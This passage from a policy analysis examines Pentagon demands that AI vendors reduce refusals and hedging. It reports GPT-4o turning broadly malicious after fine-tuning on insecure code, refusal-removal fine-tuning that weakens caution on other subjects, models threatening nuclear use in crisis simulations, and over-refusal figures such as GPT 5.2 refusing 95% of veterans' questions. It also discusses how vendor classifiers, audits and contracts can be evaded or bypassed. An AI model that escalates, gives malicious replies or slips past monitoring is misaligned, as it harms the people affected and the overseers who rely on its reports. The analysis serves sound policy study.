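The models answered the examiners' questions about deterrence, military campaigns and threats to the United States. Gemini declined to name a favourite deterrence theorist, saying it had no personal opinions, and Claude declined to claim military service. The complaints about ChatGPT were that it was brief, repetitive and "buzzwordy". GPT 5.2 had refused 95% of EdgeRunner's questions, so a model's willingness to discuss strategy does not reliably predict how it will handle a Special Forces veteran's questions.

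Claude's lead is less certain than the published statistics imply. Only eight examiners took part, they knew which model they were grading, and the analysis counted each examiner's several scores separately. Gemini was also at a disadvantage because its speech became garbled as the sessions went on. Even so, all three panels ranked Claude first, so on this evidence the Pentagon was removing a model that its own teachers rated best at strategy.

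### What retraining can change

Developers can reduce refusals after a model's main training, but doing so weakens its other abilities somewhat, and FitzGerald and colleagues found that this loss grew as refusals approached zero. Training on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves outside that subject, which gives vendors another reason for caution.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The retrained model gave malicious or otherwise disturbing replies about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none on the same questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

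Two of the control experiments weaken this argument against building a mission model. Models trained only to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same broadly malicious behaviour. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent a model appears to have in its training examples matters more than their content. Examples in which a model helps an authorised officer plan a lawful operation seem closer to those where the user asked for flawed code than to those where the flaws were hidden.

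Training a model to refuse less on one subject may also make it less cautious on subjects the developer meant to leave alone, even if it does not turn malicious. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) reduced refusals on one subject at a time in two small open models. In one, Mistral 7B, cutting refusals of cybersecurity requests from 67% to 6% also lowered refusals of other dangerous requests from 94% to 64%. When they targeted those dangerous requests instead, refusals of prompts involving religious bias dropped from 96.5% to 39.5%. They could restore much of the lost caution, but not always all of it.

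The cybersecurity change barely affected the model's score on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. The same change reduced caution much less in the other model, Qwen 7B, whose refusals of dangerous requests fell only from 98% to 91%. The size of the side effect is therefore hard to predict from one model to the next. Both models are also far smaller than any the Pentagon buys from a frontier developer.

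Later work suggests that developers may be able to prevent the worst effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad change to a pattern of internal activity that exists before retraining. In one experiment, suppressing that pattern throughout training cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while attempts to repair the model afterwards did not remove the tendency. Developers would therefore do better to plan for side effects before training than to try to fix them later.

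This research supports developers agreeing to the Pentagon's demand for fewer refusals, provided the vendor tests the new model on subjects well outside military work. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for that testing. FitzGerald and colleagues want to eliminate refusals of legitimate military questions, but they also recommend keeping the safety behaviours that don't obstruct a mission.

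A demand for more confident answers could be riskier than a demand for fewer refusals. Betley and colleagues cite other experiments in which models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips gave misaligned replies up to 40% of the time. Intelligence assessments written with more certainty than the evidence supports are also bad advice. None of these experiments used such assessments as training data, so a vendor would have to test their effect before agreeing to the demand.

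## Whether more assertive analysis is better analysis

Fewer refusals help a staff officer only if the answers that replace them are good. Less hedging is harder to ask for, because some caveats carry information the officer needs. American intelligence agencies wrote rules about hedging by human analysts long before they had language models.

### What the intelligence standard asks for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets those rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive's main text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms, each tied to a percentage range.

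| Term | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

No term on ODNI's list of likelihood terms covers 100%, so an analyst who wrote that the battalion in the wood will attack would break the rules. An analyst who wrote that it might attack but that no firm conclusion is possible would also break them, because "might" is not on the list and ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Anyone who thinks models hedge too much can cite that passage.

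But the directive also requires most of the caveats that a model told to hedge less might drop. Analysts have to describe the quality and age of their sources, state their assumptions, assess other plausible explanations and name the signs that would change the estimate.

In this system, likelihood is the chance that an event happens, and confidence is how good the analyst's grounds are for the estimate. An analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that an attack is very likely if it rests on one informant. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. An instruction to "be more confident" is therefore ambiguous. The model could raise its 30% estimate of an attack or overstate the strength of three thin reports, and neither would improve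 the analysis.

The National Intelligence University found that intelligence agencies apply confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them. The likelihood terms can also mislead. "Unlikely" covers both a 30% and a 44% chance of attack, and a commander who read only the word might leave the reserve company where it is. A model can easily give the percentage along with the term.

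The directive offers less support to a customer who wants recommendations. ODNI asks analysts to address "opportunities for action", but bars them from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy. If a model estimates the chance of an attack and recommends a strike in the same reply, the recommendation could bias the estimate in its favour.

ODNI wrote these rules for intelligence agencies' reports, and its *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director last approved them in June 2023. Much of a brigade staff's work may fall outside them, but they still bind an intelligence analyst who copies a model's estimate into a report.

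### When a model should commit

Some tasks require a yes-or-no decision instead of a probability. An agent has to continue or stop, and a site is either on a target list or off it. For these tasks, a model needs a rule for when to commit to an answer.

Suppose that a correct judgement is worth 1 point to the staff, a wrong one costs 4 points, and abstaining costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the judgement is correct, committing to it is worth, on average:

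*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8, so the model should commit only when it is more than 80% confident. Now suppose the penalty for abstaining is half a point, because the staff lose time finding the answer elsewhere. The model should then commit whenever 5*p* − 4 is greater than −0.5, which means whenever it is more than 70% confident. In general, if the penalty is *c* for an error and *d* for abstaining, the threshold is (*c* − *d*) / (*c* + 1).

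| Cost of an error | Cost of abstaining | Commit above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 19 | 0 | 95% |

Much of the dispute about assertive models is over the two cost columns, which measure the harm from an error and the harm from abstaining. Emil Michael's examples, the agent that halts halfway and the missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, are cases where abstaining is very harmful. With a 2 in the abstention column, the threshold falls to 40%, so the model should always answer a yes-or-no question, because one of the two answers is at least 50% likely. Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons concerns the harm from an error, which for an unsupervised weapon could be far more than 19 times the value of a correct decision. Michael and Dario Amodei could therefore agree on how accurate a model is and still disagree about how it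 should behave.

A developer could use this in negotiations. It could ask the Pentagon to estimate the harm from an error and from a delay in each kind of task, then tune and test the model against those figures, instead of simply accepting or rejecting a demand for "less hedging". The published contract text contains no such figures.

The rule doesn't account for one mistake being worse than the other, which matters a good deal in war. At a 30% chance of attack, the model's best yes-or-no judgement is that the battalion will not attack. Its confidence in that judgement is 70%, which is exactly on the threshold with the half-point penalty for delay. But moving the reserve company needlessly does far less harm than being caught unprepared, so the two answers need different thresholds. It is better, where the task allows, for a model to report the 30% and let the commander, who knows how much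 harm each mistake would do, decide how to respond.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. When each error loses 4 points, judgements that are right 90% of the time gain an average of half a point each. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 57% of the time loses an average of 1.15 points per judgement, and would keep making those judgements under the rule.

### Overconfident officials and timid analysts

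The 57% figure comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), for which Friedman tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four institutions for advanced military education, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, and some were forecasts.

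The officials made 63,130 judgements and were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups in the study showed the same bias. It also appeared when officials used words instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

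Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

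Friedman gave a random group of officials a text, about two minutes long, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. Officials who read it had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Even the group that read it would have done better on average by answering 50% to every question.

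These were quick survey answers, so they are better evidence about intuition than about finished intelligence work. The distinction matters because some scholars hold the opposite view, that professional culture makes analysts too timid. The best evidence for that view in Friedman's review of earlier work is a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat. Those forecasts were systematically underconfident. Of two smaller studies of American intelligence judgements, one found marked overconfidence that lessened over time, and the other found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

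The Canadian result and Friedman's are compatible if officials start out too sure and an office's reviews and habits then make its written forecasts too cautious. If a model has learned the same excess caution, the Pentagon is right to want firmer estimates from it. If events the model puts at 70% happen 85% of the time, it should give them a higher number. But deleting the explanation of what is uncertain doesn't make the number more accurate. The Pentagon could find out whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by scoring its past estimates against what happened.

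### When a model guesses

A model that answers more readily may also guess when it lacks the information to answer, as DeepSeek R1 presumably did with some of EdgeRunner's unanswerable questions. Testers can measure this with a guessing rate. They take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know.

A model with a high guessing rate can still be the better choice for some purposes, because the rate doesn't measure how many questions the model gets right. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, for 24 errors. Model B answers only 40 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest, for 6 errors. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, A finishes slightly ahead, with 36 points against 34. If each error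 loses 4, A scores −36 and B scores 16. Model A might reasonably suit an office that drafts routine briefings, but an office that checks target lists should buy B.

A contract clause limiting refusals could accidentally reward guessing. EdgeRunner's benchmark of veterans' questions counted admissions of missing information separately from refusals, but a cruder test might count "I don't know" as a refusal. A developer trying to meet the limit could then lower its refusal rate by training the model to make up answers.

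### Recommendations in simulated crises

The evidence on recommending action comes mostly from simulations. The largest recent one is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

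All eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers in these crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models threatened it far more often. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models. The rate also depended on which country the model was advising, averaging 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may be sound strategy, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

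The models' inconsistency is the more useful finding for a commander. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once gets one firm recommendation and can't tell that the next run might contradict it. Telling the model to drop caveats would make this worse by removing the only sign of doubt. Running the question several times and reporting how the answers split would take more computing but give the officer a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

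Consistency alone does not make analysis better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer five times on 72% of these questions. It recommended inaction more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often and DeepSeek 8.3 points more often, while most of the other models showed no significant change. A staff officer who writes an alarmed prompt may therefore get a more forceful recommendation from some models on the same facts.

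The models hardly ever refused these questions. Even GPT-5.2, which had refused 95% of the veterans' questions, would choose between nuclear threats and conventional force. The military can therefore sometimes get assertive recommendations without negotiating the removal of any restrictions.

The format makes the models look more decisive than they are, because they had to pick from a list. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine options or attach conditions. All 14 such answers about arms control proposed cooperating on certain terms. Conditional cooperation is a good recommendation, though a customer might call it hedging.

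Results from other simulations are more worrying. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis over many turns. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and under pressure they reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

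Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. None of these studies compared hedging and more assertive versions of the same model. The studies are good evidence that current models give unstable and sometimes forceful advice, but they do not show whether training a model to hedge less would make it escalate more.

### What a firm answer does to the reader

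Confident advice does more harm if its readers believe it too easily. Part of Friedman's study offers evidence on whether officials do. For 280 questions, he asked half the officials for the chance that a claim was true and the other half for the chance that the opposite was true. For example, one group judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other judged whether ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but they came to 110% overall and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

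Officials therefore tended to believe whichever claim they happened to see. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false, and that they tend to agree with what they are asked to consider. An officer who reads that the battalion will attack probably starts out inclined to believe it. Friedman proposes weighing several explanations at once, which Directive 203 also requires. A model could give separate probabilities for an attack, an exercise and a deception. That would be more definite than "no firm conclusion is possible" and would sway the officer less than a single prediction.

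The officials were judging survey statements, so applying the findings to AI advice is an inference. A direct test would give two groups of officers the same estimate, one in firm wording and the other in hedged wording, and compare which group made better decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of models' tendencies on human decisions to future research. People on both sides of the argument cite an actual strike.

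### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

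Most accounts of the Minab school strike begin with an out-of-date record. Just Security reports that the building, once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, including a playground, but that the information never reached the main targeting database.

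The accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Bloomberg's sources said that Palantir's Maven system included the school among the sites it recommended for attack that day, and that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

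Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human mistake in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its own sources. It adds that public information showed a school there, but that reviewers who relied on the old record and did not compare satellite photographs had little reason to doubt that record. Such errors also happen without AI. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

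The two versions conflict less than their headlines suggest. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and a person with enough time could have caught the error. The versions still differ on whether anyone would have caught it if the software had been slower or the staff had trusted it less. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions very quickly, with fewer chances to verify it. This reading is the most plausible on the public evidence, though it depends heavily on anonymous sources.

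Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei has said he does not know what part Claude played and that a human makes the final decision. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. David Petraeus, the retired general, also believes a person made the decision, but this was his own assessment and he did not cite the inquiry.

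O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude handled the record of the school at all, how long anyone spent reviewing the target, or whether Maven's recommendation came with a warning about the information's age. The last question matters most to the argument about assertive models. Directive 203 lists the "age and continued currency of information" among the things analysts should describe. A recommendation that gave the record's date would have been more hedged and more useful, provided the staff had time to act on it.

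Better software might have prompted that doubt. Some targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder. A military that wants such a tool has to accept that it would slow some strikes.

The way commanders measure success can have the opposite effect. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. If commanders count only targets struck, a wrong target adds as much to the total as a right one. Errors then appear to carry no penalty, and the threshold for committing falls to zero.

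Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody "checks the answer afterwards", whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without a check after a strike, nobody can work out how often a model's firm recommendations are right, and a developer cannot calibrate the next version. Lewis said that vendors don't supply features that prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

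## Whether negotiated limits can be enforced

To enforce a negotiated limit, a vendor must be able to detect a breach and respond to it. Both are difficult on classified networks, where the customer controls most of the information. OpenAI says its red lines are "more enforceable" than Anthropic's were because it relies on its cloud filters and engineers with security clearances as well as contract wording.

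### Contract wording

A contract's definition of a breach does not help anyone detect one, and the definition itself can be uncertain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A bill before the U.S. Congress applies the term to weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator supervises. Amodei's red line covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. If a drone swarm chose and attacked its own targets while an officer watched, ready to stop it, the swarm would be autonomous under the bill but might not cross Amodei's red line.

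Terms about a model's behaviour can be easier to check. If a clause required that events the model called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, both sides could measure whether the model met it. A ban on "excessive hedging" would leave them arguing about what counts as excessive.

### Filters in the vendor's cloud

Unlike contract wording, a filter can stop a prohibited use as it happens. OpenAI says its cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because it can run and update its own classifiers.

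That claim is too strong. A classifier judges the text of requests and replies, so it is likely to catch an instruction to compile a file on a named American. It is much less likely to catch a prohibited use when an application sends the model twelve sets of coordinates and asks which are closest to a road, because the list could be for a supply convoy or an air strike. OpenAI's limit on weapons also depends on human control, and a classifier can't detect whether an officer reviewed the list before anyone fired.

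OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on an edge device, which its contract does not allow. That restriction bars a drone from carrying an OpenAI model out of radio range, but a cloud model could still pick targets and send their coordinates over a network to a weapon that then flies itself.

OpenAI says it decides how its filters work, whereas Google has to help adjust its filters when the government asks. Google's filters can therefore catch a careless or rogue user, but they cannot restrain the department itself. Each request to loosen a filter does give Google a hint of what the military is trying to do on a network that Google cannot see into.

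OpenAI's control may not last. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Awesome Capital's blog post *Trump signs order accelerating AI in defense* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. Updating a classifier arguably modifies the system, and users may feel that a stricter classifier degrades it. If the Pentagon puts that instruction into its contracts, OpenAI might need permission for each change, leaving it little better placed than Google.

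### Engineers and auditors

Engineers with clearances can notice things a filter misses, such as what a list of coordinates is for and who checks it. But they see only the offices they work in, and their job is to help the customer. An engineer who discovers a breach cannot describe classified details to a manager who lacks a clearance, so executives may never learn enough to end the contract.

An audit relies on records, and the customer usually holds them. Claude Gov gave every prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The published passages of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon do not give OpenAI a right to inspect the Pentagon's logs, though the blacked-out section on system oversight might.

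A vendor could audit a model's behaviour without reading any secrets. Each month, its engineers with security clearances could put the same few hundred invented questions to the installed model and compare the answers with those of the version the vendor delivered. A sudden fall in refusals or caveats would suggest that someone had changed a filter or the system instructions. The test would miss instructions that apply only inside a particular application.

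### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms. Federal purchasing rules can make that hard. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to keep working while the two sides dispute an alleged breach. In the meantime, the contractor must comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the government. A contractor that stops work could itself be in breach. Officials also report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other officials consult those reports when they award new contracts.

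The disputes clause may not bind the frontier developers, whose 2025 awards were exempt from the main purchasing rules. A developer could therefore negotiate more freedom to leave. But threatening to leave gives it less leverage now that the Pentagon has several cleared suppliers.

The government can also threaten to end the contract. The June memorandum requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) likewise says the memorandum directs agencies to terminate agreements over a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with administration policy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports only that agencies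 "may" do so. On either reading, a vendor that often enforced its limits would give the Pentagon grounds to replace it. In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Palantir and the customer's own machines

Limits are harder still to enforce when the user gets the vendor's model through another company. Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir, an integrator (a company that builds other firms' models into its own software). An integrator can write the system instructions and decide how much of each reply appears on the officer's screen.

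Even if a developer persuades the Pentagon that its model should always give a probability and the age of its sources, the integrator could still tell the model to answer in one line, or display a ranked list of targets without the probabilities. The officer would then have a more assertive tool even though nobody had retrained the model or switched off a filter. The developer could require the integrator to pass the caveats on, but would have to trust the integrator to report breaches by its own customer.

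There is no public evidence that Palantir removed caveats from Claude's answers. But Amodei did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, which suggests that a vendor may know little about how its model is used when customers get it through an integrator.

A vendor also gives up most of its control when the customer runs the model on its own machines. The vendor can no longer update the filters or cut off access, though the behavior it trained into the model remains. Armed forces have good reason to want this arrangement, because an enemy may jam the link to remote servers. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists AI for these "denied environments" among a subcommittee's items of special interest.

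Whether the trained habits last depends on who may alter the model. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance for its contracting officers on obtaining intellectual property rights in AI systems. The Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade these systems, and Trope writes that it might do so without the original developer, depending on what the parties negotiate. If a developer granted those rights and delivered the model's numerical weights, the customer could train the refusals away. The clause on modification may therefore affect the model's behaviour more than the clause on permitted uses.

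### Models that any buyer can modify

With an open-weight model, the buyer does not need to negotiate over how the model behaves, because anyone can download the published weights, run them privately and retrain them. OpenAI's safety stack and cleared engineers have no role in a system like EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b.

Mushtaq and colleagues found that retraining can remove most of a small open model's refusals on one subject and weaken its caution on others. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot prevent such retraining or repair the side effects.

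Government policy encourages the use of open models. The June memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI where appropriate, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reports that the administration's new safety reviews of frontier models also exempt open ones. An executive briefed on the policy told the newspaper that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

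Open models weaken a vendor's bargaining position most on tasks that don't need the best model. Many of them come from Chinese firms, which the Pentagon would presumably not trust with classified work, and removing a model's refusals makes it somewhat less capable. That loss may be acceptable for routine summaries, but the Pentagon still has reason to bargain with the frontier developers for difficult analysis.

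### Directive 3000.09

If vendors cannot enforce their own limits, the alternative is for the government to bind itself. The main rule on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force and sets up a review process for autonomous weapons.

The directive has two weaknesses as a substitute for a vendor's red line. The term "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and called for yearly reviews after that.

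A rewrite of the directive could leave the Pentagon with different rules for different models. OpenAI says its contract follows the version in force when it was signed. Google's requirement of "appropriate human oversight", as reported, isn't tied to a date. If a new directive required less human control, the Pentagon might have to apply the old standard to ChatGPT and the new one to Gemini.

In her letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to change the directive, how the department decides what level of human judgement is appropriate, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information. She also asked for the full text of the eight companies' contracts, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She set a deadline of 20 July, and no reply has become public. Congress has powers that vendors lack, but like them it depends on the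 Pentagon for information.

### The defence bill

In April, when Google signed its classified agreement, Congress was far from passing any guardrails for military AI, according to Axios. By the summer, members of both parties had introduced bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes one from three House members that would require a human to make the final decision on lethal force. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also require detailed records of how commanders chose targets and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.

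Such limits are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

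The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would in effect override the June memorandum by keeping humans in the kill chain. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills are.

The House proposal is more relevant to assertive models. The subcommittee's text from May would require the Pentagon to update its rules within a year and extend them to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would include a planning tool that advised a brigade to strike the fuel trucks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called this a "big change".

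But the House text leaves the Pentagon to write the standards for testing, auditing and human involvement. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the House failed to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. The House section on AI systems that recommend actions does not mention refusals or expressions of doubt, though its testing requirement could lead the Pentagon to measure both. The House text would also write into law Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days.

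On 8 December the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on the committee's bill and the one the House passed in July. They did not say in their brief announcement what happened to the AI provisions. The bill does not bind the Pentagon until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues for leaving the decision to the government partly by comparing models to missiles. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told Amodei at their February meeting that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. The comparison works well for decisions about whom to attack but less well for reliability, because testers can measure a missile's range and accuracy much more easily than a language model's behaviour. Raytheon can also leave targeting to the Pentagon and still warn that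 a missile won't reach the target.

The main argument for vendors' limits is that the law has gaps. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group, told Axios that congressional attention had not matched "the deepening linkage" between privately built AI and the military. Until Congress acts, a vendor's red line may be the only explicit limit on a lawful but dangerous use. By contrast, the June memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

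Elected government has a better claim than AI developers to decide which uses are permitted, because it has a mandate from voters and better means of enforcement. Congress can hold classified hearings, pay for independent testing and order the Pentagon to keep records, but it has to use those powers. The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

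The vendor has a better claim to decide how its model expresses doubt, because it can test and correct the model before delivery. Laws might also outlast the weaknesses they were meant to address. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. Congress could avoid much of that problem by requiring tests and records rather than a set level of caution.

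## What the law lets the government do to a vendor that refuses

A government that dislikes a vendor's terms can stop buying from it, but on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration went much further against Anthropic. Trump barred every federal agency from using Claude. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this meant that military suppliers could not pay for Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

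The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supports such a wide boycott. The designation itself rests on two statutes, and Anthropic has so far won its case under one and lost under the other. Hegseth never carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether that law could force a developer to change a model.

### Two supply-chain laws

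Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack through their components. It added the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018. Hegseth invoked both on 3 March. The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but a few words differ.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
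|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon must do | Consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though it can act at once on urgent national security grounds |
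| Whom it binds | Contractors and subcontractors that supply technology for national security systems | The Pentagon, and contractors that build the product into its information systems |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result so far | Anthropic won in August | The Pentagon won in September |

National security systems include those used to handle intelligence or command forces, and those that form part of a weapon. The 2010 law does not cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally, so a company building a radar could still use Claude for its payroll.

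### The San Francisco case

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, the boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim.

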